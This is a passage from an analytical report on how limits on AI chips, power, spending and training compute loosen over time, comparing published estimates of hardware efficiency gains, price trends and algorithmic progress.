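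The speed of these leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), their power needs by 2.0 (1.6 to 2.2) and their speed per watt by 1.34 (1.25 to 1.43). Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately, so dividing 2.5 by 2.0 gives 1.25 rather than 1.34. Power growth of 1.87 a year would make the three figures consistent, and it is well within the confidence interval for power.

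The 1.34 rests mostly on estimated power, because owners had reported power for only 15% of the systems. For the rest, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the chips' rated power by the overhead factors, using the same 2.03 for every type of chip. Their estimates correlate closely with the reported figures where both exist (0.97), but the method cannot detect savings in servers or networks. It also compares peak speed with peak power, which leaves out utilisation. The trend therefore mostly reflects the ratings of the chips that owners installed, and it jumps whenever a new generation arrives. Traditional supercomputers provide some outside support, since the efficiency of the best of them grew by a factor of 1.31 a year between 2013 and 2023.

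Estimates of annual efficiency growth are higher for leading chips computing with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) bases its estimate on leading GPUs and Google's TPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that computation per watt grows 55.4% a year for Nvidia's best chips.

| Estimate | Sample | Period | Number format | Gain per year |
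|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 43 AI chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 26% |
| Pilz and colleagues | Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 16-bit | 34% |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading GPUs and TPUs | to 2024 | 16-bit | 40% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia's best chip each year | 2007–2025 | 16-bit, with 32-bit for early chips | 55% |

Most of the gap between the last figure and the others comes from the one-time jump that tensor cores and 16-bit hardware brought. Without that jump, and after allowing for the 8.6% annual rise in rated power, computation per watt grows about 37% a year. Pilz and colleagues' data start in 2019, when the leading systems already had tensor cores. New supercomputers also keep using chips for some years after their release, so supercomputer trends can lag behind chip trends.

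The 32-bit estimate is low because it leaves out tensor cores. The most efficient AI chip in that study, Nvidia's L40, performs 3×10^11 32-bit operations per second per watt. The H100 performs 1.4×10^12 16-bit operations per second per watt, and the 16-bit format is more relevant to AI training.

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, gives two inconsistent figures for efficiency growth: 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles in 2.1 years, and a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of only 29%. The longer time probably comes from Epoch AI's 2023 study, which found that figure for general GPUs on 32-bit numbers. The 40% fits its 2024 estimate of a two-year doubling time. However, the overview also describes the B200 of 2024 as roughly three times as efficient as the A100 of 2020, which works out at 32% a year, closer to the slower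 rate.

More recent evidence is mixed. Computation per watt rose 45% in the three years from the H100 to the B300, or 13% a year. But Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while its *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for power capacity. Together these imply that computation per watt grew about 40% a year. This is not an independent check, because Epoch AI often works out a site's computing capacity from its power and the chips its owner probably bought.

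A planning range of 1.3× to 1.4× a year therefore seems reasonable for training. Rated hardware has improved more slowly for work that depends on memory, with the memory bandwidth per watt of Nvidia's best chips growing by 19.4% a year.

### What 15 MW buys after one, two and four years

In March 2025, 15 MW could run about 10,000 H100s. The table shows how many H100-equivalents the same power would support at later dates if the owner filled the site with new chips each time.

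| Gain per watt | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% a year (H100 to B300) | 11,300 | 12,800 | 16,300 |
| 34% a year (leading supercomputers) | 13,400 | 18,000 | 32,200 |
| 40% a year (leading chips) | 14,000 | 19,600 | 38,400 |
| 55.4% a year (Nvidia's best, with tensor cores) | 15,500 | 24,100 | 58,300 |

If computation per watt grows 34% a year, a 100-day run at 15 MW would go from 3.4×10^25 to about 1.1×10^26 FLOP in four years, not counting any improvement in algorithms.

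Colossus 2, the successor to the cluster behind the 15 MW figure, offers a rough check. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the power of its computing equipment at about 946 MW in November 2026, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the cluster's capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If cooling and losses multiply the power by 1.4, each H100-equivalent needs about 880 watts, and 15 MW would support 17,000 of them. Twenty months of growth in computation per watt at 34% to 40% a year would give 16,300 to 17,500. The close agreement depends on the assumed multiplier, since 1.2 would give nearly 20,000.

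Gradual replacement delays these gains, as it does under a chip quota. If chips stay in service for four years and efficiency grows 34% a year, the site does about 59% of the work it could do with only new chips.

Sites with older chips can therefore improve much faster than the trend. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of computing equipment in September 2026, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That would raise computing capacity per megawatt 2.7-fold in about two years, compared with a twofold gain at the trend rate of 40% a year.

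## Spending limits: computation per dollar

Power and spending quotas have loosened at similar rates. Epoch AI finds that watts per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computation per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same pace. An inspector can read 15 MW off a meter, but the amount of computing that $260 million buys (the price of the running example's 10,000 H100s) depends on who pays, when and for what.

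### Which payments count

A limit on purchases does not restrict renting, so an owner could spend a $260 million quota on H100s and then rent as many again from a cloud company. If the quota also counts rent, the drafters have to decide how a year's rent compares with a purchase. H100s actually rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026), so 10,000 chips would cost about $240 million a year. With an annual allowance of $260 million, an owner could rent about 10,800 H100s for one year or buy 10,000 and keep them for four years, so a quota that treats both payments alike encourages owners to buy.

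Electricity adds little to the cost of computation. Running the 10,000 chips at 15 MW takes about 131,000 MWh a year, which costs $10.5 million at an assumed $80 per MWh, or 4% of the price of the chips. A separate limit on electricity spending would work as a crude energy quota, but a state that sets its own electricity prices could loosen the limit by lowering them.

A cap on a company's whole AI budget would also cover staff and data. Epoch AI's analysis of leading AI companies found that chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of their spending. A company under such a cap could move money from salaries and data to chips, but moving all of it would increase the company's computing only 1.6- to 1.9-fold. Unlike a cap on hardware spending, the broad cap would also limit what the company pays researchers to find better algorithms, but it would be looser for a state with low wages.

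### What the average dollar has bought

The most useful estimate for a purchasing quota is one that Epoch AI published in August 2026. It covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all the chips sold by the total that buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

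The chips that buyers spent the most on count the most in this estimate. In constant 2025 dollars, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, it rose by 45% a year.

Estimates over longer periods are lower. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips estimates that computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. It also reports that the H100 of 2022 performs 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which would be growth of 60% a year, but it seems to compare the H100's 8-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed. On 16-bit numbers, the H100 is 52 times as fast and cost six times as much, so computation per dollar rose just under ninefold, or 43% a year.

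The 49% annual growth rate also depends on number formats. Epoch AI measures performance in TPP, and the TPP of Nvidia's GB300 comes from its unusually fast 4-bit mode. By that measure, the GB300 gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but it gives only about 1.5 times as much for training in 8-bit or 16-bit formats. If Epoch AI's quarterly data used the lower figure for the GB300, the fitted growth would fall from 49% to about 40% a year.

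Training costs provide a rough check. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year and the cost 3.5-fold, so each dollar has bought about 43% more training computation each year. That figure includes any change in utilisation, which chip prices leave out. A planning range of 1.3× to 1.5× a year seems reasonable for the hardware gain, with the top end for owners who can train in 4-bit formats.

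How much a quota loosens also depends on whether the allowance renews. Suppose an owner may spend $260 million every year, performance per dollar grows 49% a year and chips last four years. The first year's budget buys 10,000 H100-equivalents, and after the fourth purchase the owner has about 80,000. Without hardware progress, the owner would still have 40,000.

### Why a limit ages fastest just before a new chip

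The 49% is an average, and growth was very uneven from year to year. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The table uses Epoch AI's quarterly data to show how much more computing the same inflation-adjusted sum bought one year after a quota's starting date.

| Quota set in | Computing bought by the same sum a year later |
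|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 1.0× |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 1.2× |
| First quarter of 2024 | 1.7× |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2.2× |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.8× |

While a chip is on sale, its price tends to fall slowly. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a drop of 13%. A new generation brings a large gain in performance for a moderate increase in price, and buyers switch to it quickly. Blackwell chips accounted for none of the spending in the third quarter of 2024, 20% in the fourth, and 79% in the fourth quarter of 2025. A quota set in the third quarter of 2024 would have been based on how much computation a dollar bought in H100s, a figure that soon became obsolete.

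The method may explain part of the contrast. Epoch AI uses a single price for each chip except the H100 and H200, so its series misses any discounts on older models, which would have spread the gains more evenly. But an owner under a quota could also increase its computing per dollar faster than the market as a whole. An owner who spent the whole allowance on GB200s in the last quarter of 2024 would have got 1.9 times as much computing per dollar as one who bought H100s that quarter.

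Growth had slowed again by the end of 2025, to less than 3% in the last quarter. The next jump may already be under way, as Nvidia had begun shipping its Vera Rubin generation in volume by November 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Parties to a spending quota would do better to schedule reviews around chip launches than at fixed dates.

### Whose price counts

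The chips on sale in 2025 differed almost twentyfold in performance per dollar. The table shows what $260 million would have bought at Epoch AI's prices. The figures are for the fourth quarter, except the H20's, which is for the third.

| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents for $260 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.32 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 17,600 |
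| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 23,300 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 43,800 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 58,800 |

Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap largely because Epoch AI values them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. It values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) gives Nvidia's gross margin as 74.8%, so production costs were about a quarter of revenue. That margin covers the whole company, but data-centre products brought in 93% of the quarter's revenue. If Nvidia kept its chips for itself and a quota counted only production costs, Nvidia would get about four times as much computation per dollar as a customer. A difference that large could explain all of the TPU v6e's 2.5-fold lead over the GB300.

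A spending quota therefore favours companies that design their own chips, and gives others a reason to start. A state that controls its chipmakers could also easily manipulate the quota by ordering them to sell at cost or at a loss. The drafters could instead require chips to be valued at market prices, but most TPUs have never had one, because Google has used them itself or rented them out and only recently began selling them directly to outside customers.

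Export controls distort prices in the other direction. The H20, Nvidia's export chip, gives less than a seventh of the GB300's performance per dollar. If the United States and China agreed to equal spending limits, and Chinese buyers could get nothing better than the H20, the American limit would permit more than seven times as much computing.

The parties could avoid most of these disputes by agreeing on a reference price for each type of chip. The quota would then not depend on invoices. It would in effect be a chip count in which expensive chips count for more, and whoever set the reference price of a new chip would decide how much that chip loosened the quota.

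### Inflation, exchange rates and shortages

Inflation slightly slows the erosion of a spending limit. The gap between Epoch AI's two growth rates, 49% in constant dollars and 45% in current dollars, corresponds to inflation of about 3% a year. A quota fixed in current dollars loses that much purchasing power each year. Indexing the quota to consumer prices would restore that purchasing power, so the limit would loosen slightly faster. Indexing would also require a rule for missing data. The United States published no consumer price index for October 2025 because of a government shutdown, so Epoch AI averaged November and December to get a figure for the quarter.

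Exchange rates can matter more, because they can move by more than 3% in a month. Suppose the yuan falls by 10% against the dollar. A Chinese company that buys Chinese chips at unchanged yuan prices could then buy 11% more of them under a dollar quota. Under a yuan quota, it could buy 10% fewer imported chips.

Shortages have had the largest recent effect, at least on rents. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). A fixed rental budget would buy 15% to 17% fewer hours at the new rates. 东方财富网 reports that on Nvidia's November earnings call, finance chief Colette Kress described customers renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. For those customers, a fixed quota on rental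 spending would have bought as little as half as much chip time, even though the chips were older.

Epoch AI expected something like this. Its *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure rests on rough proxies, such as Google's own token counts, but the price of computing would rise even if demand were growing half as fast. Memory is another bottleneck. The fast memory next to the processor is the most expensive part of an AI chip, and in December 2025 an executive at Micron, one of the three main makers of this memory, called the mismatch between supply and demand the worst in 25 years in the industry.

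A shortage tightens a spending quota only until supply recovers. If the parties raise the limit to compensate, they have to lower it again afterward, or the owner will be able to buy far more than they intended. If a quota instead limits the total value of the chips an owner holds, and the authority values them at market prices, rising rental prices for chips could push the owner over the limit without any new purchases.

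An authority would also have to choose among price measures that differ. EconoTimes puts the median advertised price of an H100-hour in mid-October 2026 at $3.53, compared with $2.74 in transactions. The running example's 100-day run would cost $85 million at the advertised price and $66 million at the transaction price. Prices for newer chips also move quickly. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) implies that the B300's premium over the B200 shrank from 27% to 14% in one week of November, though it uses a different index, whose levels are not comparable with the H100 prices.

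### The falling price of a fixed result

Chip rents and model prices can move in opposite directions. In November 2026, GPU rents rose while the average price customers paid per token fell 39% from the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models. To measure how much capability a dollar buys, researchers track the lowest cost of reaching a given test score, which reflects gains in both hardware and algorithms.

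*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens the model used on the benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged per token. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, can have a low price per token but a high cost per answer. The main results exclude any model that, when it was released, was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one.

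To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because competition keeps the price of running them close to cost. They then divided the rate of decline by 1.43, the annual gain from hardware. The table gives the yearly fall in cost, with 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | All good-value models | Open-weight only | Open-weight, without hardware gains |
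|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a five- to tenfold fall each year, with algorithms accounting for a factor of about three. That factor changes little with the hardware estimate. To remove the effect of hardware, they divide by 1.43, which comes from treating an earlier Epoch AI figure of 30% a year as a fall in cost. Epoch AI had described it as a rise in performance per dollar, which would make the divisor 1.30 and the algorithmic gain about 3.5. With the newer figure of 49%, the algorithmic gain is 3.1.

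The choice of models matters far more. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone. Restricting the sample to good-value models makes sense for a quota, since an owner with a limited budget would look for those. But the threefold rate then describes the best available choice and is a poor guide to the typical model.

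Epoch AI's own estimate is higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the work, gives an example from GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

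Costs fall fastest when a capability is new. They fall 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, and the later rate is a better guide to technical progress. The later rate is also close to the rates that Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models, where margins are thin.

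A third method gives a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for quality with benchmark scores. Prices per token at constant quality fell about 2.1-fold a year, but the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu excluded those whose questions may have leaked into training data, the yearly price change shifted by a factor of 1.6, though the ranking of models barely changed.

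These price declines apply to a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. An owner with a fixed budget for running AI would therefore get a given capability more cheaply each year but find the best models harder to afford.

Both the five- to tenfold rate and the 13-fold rate apply to the cost of running models, not of training them, so neither is the erosion factor for a quota on training budgets. The two costs can move in opposite directions. A developer can spend more on training a small model, either by using far more data than its size would normally call for or by training it on a larger model's outputs, and so make a given score cheaper to reach when the model is run. For a training budget, the parties need a separate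 estimate of how fast training has become more efficient.

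## Training FLOP limits: estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the only thing that loosens a quota set in training FLOP. It also loosens quotas set in chips, power or spending, so a mistake about its rate affects all four. Researchers' measurements of algorithmic progress include gains from better training data and training methods as well as from better algorithms.

Algorithmic progress is also the most uncertain part of the erosion factor. Central estimates range from less than 3× to almost 60× a year, while the hardware gain is probably between 1.3× and 1.7×. At 20× a year, the running example's 3.4×10^25 FLOP would be equivalent to 6.8×10^26 of today's FLOP after one year, compared with about 10^26 at 3×.

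Researchers estimate algorithmic progress either by tracking the least compute any developer has needed to reach a fixed capability, or by fitting a statistical model that predicts the performance of many AI models from their compute and release dates.

### The least compute for a fixed result

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained open-source models released after AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year.

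Aaron Scher, the first-named author of MIRI's draft treaty, applied the method to recent language models in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which Scher uses as a sanity check, show how the calculation works. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, plus 10% for post-training, that comes to 8.6×10^24 FLOP. Scher puts a later model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, at 7.8×10^23 FLOP. It came out about seven and a half months after the first and scored higher. The compute needed had therefore fallen at least 11-fold in that time, which over a full year would be

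(8.6×10^24 / 7.8×10^23)^(12/7.5) ≈ 46.

The newer model writes out long chains of reasoning. It produced about 60 million tokens to complete the same set of benchmarks, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets part of the saving in training. Reasoning does not explain the whole gain, though, because the base models, which have had no post-training, also performed about equally well.

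For the main estimate, Scher combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The data cover about 80 models from March 2023 to September 2025. For each index score, in steps of five points, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

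| Index score reached | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median is 16×. Scher also took an average of the logarithms, with subjective weights that leave out the top three scores, and got 57×. That average depends heavily on the score of 45, without which the same weights give about 25×. The line for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with, by Epoch AI's estimates, much less compute. As Scher acknowledges, nobody had made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week, although the line stays very steep even without Grok 3.

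Taking other studies into account, Scher personally estimates algorithmic progress at 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. One commenter called the method unreliable but still expected the compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

The method is least stable for capabilities that developers have only just reached. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed this for image recognition. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, or fell 2.9-fold a year. For 88% accuracy, near the best result of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, which implies a yearly fall of about 250,000-fold. Comparing two models released close together can produce even more extreme rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every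 month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

### Fitting performance to compute and date

A statistical model can use all the models in a dataset instead of only the record holders. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did this for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss on standard collections of text. Scaling laws already related loss to a model's number of parameters, N, and amount of training data, D. The team added growth terms that let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

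loss = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β,

where t is the time in years. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the gain in effective compute is e^(n+d) a year. The team found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which later writers usually round to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range of 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. The estimate covers pre-training only.

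Loss on old text collections is a poor guide to what current models can do, and most benchmarks are too easy or too hard to compare models several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

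where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. The members of a family share a training recipe, so the differences between them come mostly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

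The result depends on choices that are hard to settle. The table shows how the result changes when one choice changes and the data stay the same. Distilled models are small models trained on the outputs of larger ones.

| Change to the method | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| None | 6× |
| Find k from Llama 2 only | 4× |
| Find k from Llama 3.1 only | 20× |
| Find k from all models | 2.7× |
| Include distilled models | 5× |
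| Follow the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× |
| Fit compute and date together by least squares | 20× |
| Track the least compute for a fixed capability | 10× |

Estimating k from all models probably gives too low a rate. Later models had more compute and better algorithms, so the fit attributes some of the algorithmic improvement to compute. The last row is a median of ten results that range from 2× to 400×, and Ho, Denain and colleagues trust it less than their main estimate.

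Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. They found that the logarithm of time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their model treats growth in time horizon as

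slope × (growth in compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency),

with each growth rate in logarithms. Once they had the slope and the growth in compute, they could solve for the algorithmic part, and got about 3.5× a year. The slope rests on only two model families, and it flattens somewhat for the largest models.

### Estimates from 2026

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a larger dataset than the studies above. It covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression separates the effect of compute from the effects of the developer and the release period, the last of which measures progress that developers share. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared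 progress was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the yearly gain was about 3.5×.

Progress varied a lot around that average. The regression coefficients imply that shared progress had reached 7.8× by the middle period, with essentially none afterwards. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain between the first and last periods was only 2.2×, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the larger half of those models, it was 51×, or about 11× a year, but that estimate is based on only 61 models.

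*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) estimated the highest score developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. It fitted curves to earlier models and checked them against later ones. The old curves still held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, but the attainable score in mathematics kept rising. On the four stable benchmarks, newer methods apparently did little to raise the best scores under a fixed FLOP limit, which is hard to reconcile with a uniform gain of 10× a year.

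In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier estimates of algorithmic progress, three for training and one for running models, and got 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The pooled figure is only a partial guide to training, because Tadepalli wanted to know how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support.

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, put the gain much higher, at about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This estimate is a judgement based on the literature and includes post-training. Ho considers the evidence poor but finds it unlikely that several different approaches would all point to rapid progress by coincidence. One of Ho's checks compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which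 took about as much compute to train but scores far higher on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. That improvement implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

Some of the difference between Ho's 10× and the older 3× comes from post-training. Anthropic has informally estimated the gain from post-training alone at 3× a year, without explaining its method. If pre-training and post-training each contributed a factor of three, the total would be 9×. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4× in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

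| Source | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizons in two model families | 3.5× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | 6×, 10× or 20× by method |
| Scher | About 80 models, 2023–2025 | 16× (median), 57× (mean) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025, no reasoning models | 3.5× (shared progress) |
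| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× (1.5–7.5) |
| Scher, personal estimate | Own results and literature | 20× (2–200) |
| Ho, personal estimate for Epoch AI | Literature | 10× (2–50) |

### Why the estimates differ

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so even large collections of benchmark scores contain few usable models. Each of Scher's lines is based on two to eight models. GPT-4 is the first point on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although it scores 21.5, because the data contain no weaker early models. A smaller model probably reached a score of 5 before GPT-4 did, and adding that model would make the line for that score less steep.

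Tracking the least compute is also more sensitive to underestimates than to overestimates. If someone underestimates a model's compute, the model may set a false record and pull the line down. An overestimate usually has no effect, because the model sets no record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave an estimate of about 200× a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

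Differences between laboratories can bias statistical estimates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so that all laboratories are equally good in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the result in either direction. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the model attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let a laboratory use less data, the model overestimates it. In Whitfill's simulation, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

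The error could be much larger in practice. Controlled experiments, which hold algorithms fixed, put the exponent for data in the scaling law at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. Whitfill's first rough guess is that the study may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of nine. If that applied to the whole gain, the estimate would fall from 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. But the exponents could differ for other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data.

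The assumption of equal quality is certainly false. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. Efficiency also varies within a company. After adjusting for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A quota holder could therefore gain more by adopting a competitor's methods than by waiting a year for the field to improve.

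Training aimed at particular benchmarks can also inflate the estimates. Developers of newer models have had more opportunity to prepare for current tests, and many older models had no training for the agent tasks that now count heavily in Scher's index. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading laboratories report with scores on those they do not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests the problem is modest, though the test could miss preparation that raises scores on both kinds of benchmark.

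The largest gap in the data is post-training compute. Most compute figures cover only pre-training, but the benchmark scores come from finished models, so any improvement from post-training appears to have required no compute. Scher believes that post-training compute was less than 10% of the pre-training total for most models in the sample, but notes that Grok 4 used a lot. The omission will matter more as developers use more compute for post-training. Estimates that leave out the benefits of post-training have the opposite problem and understate how much a quota loosens.

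Distillation raises a similar accounting question. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. A quota that also counted compute used to train the teacher or generate synthetic data would remove part of the measured gain, so the right estimate depends on what the quota counts as training.

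Most of these studies also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence against this, so a rate measured on small models may not apply to a quota of 3.4×10^25 FLOP.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Scher estimates catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic advances improve the best models developers can train with a given amount of compute. Catching up can be faster because developers already know the goal is achievable, they can train on the first model's outputs, and its methods may leak. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but does not let a developer with 10^25 FLOP go beyond the best model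 anyone has trained with that amount.

In data from Mertens and colleagues, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over at most 26 months, or at least 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. At the frontier, greater compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance, and shared progress contributed little. Compute's share may be too high, because the analysis relies on an outside estimate of 4×10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

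Which rate matters depends on whether stronger models exist outside the quota. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. Developers under that limit would first try to match existing models, so the catch-up rate would apply. At 3× a year they would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, and at 16× after less than five months. The catch-up rate also applies if a quota binds only one state or firm while its rivals keep training larger models. Denying the capped developer access to its rivals' models and methods would slow its progress.

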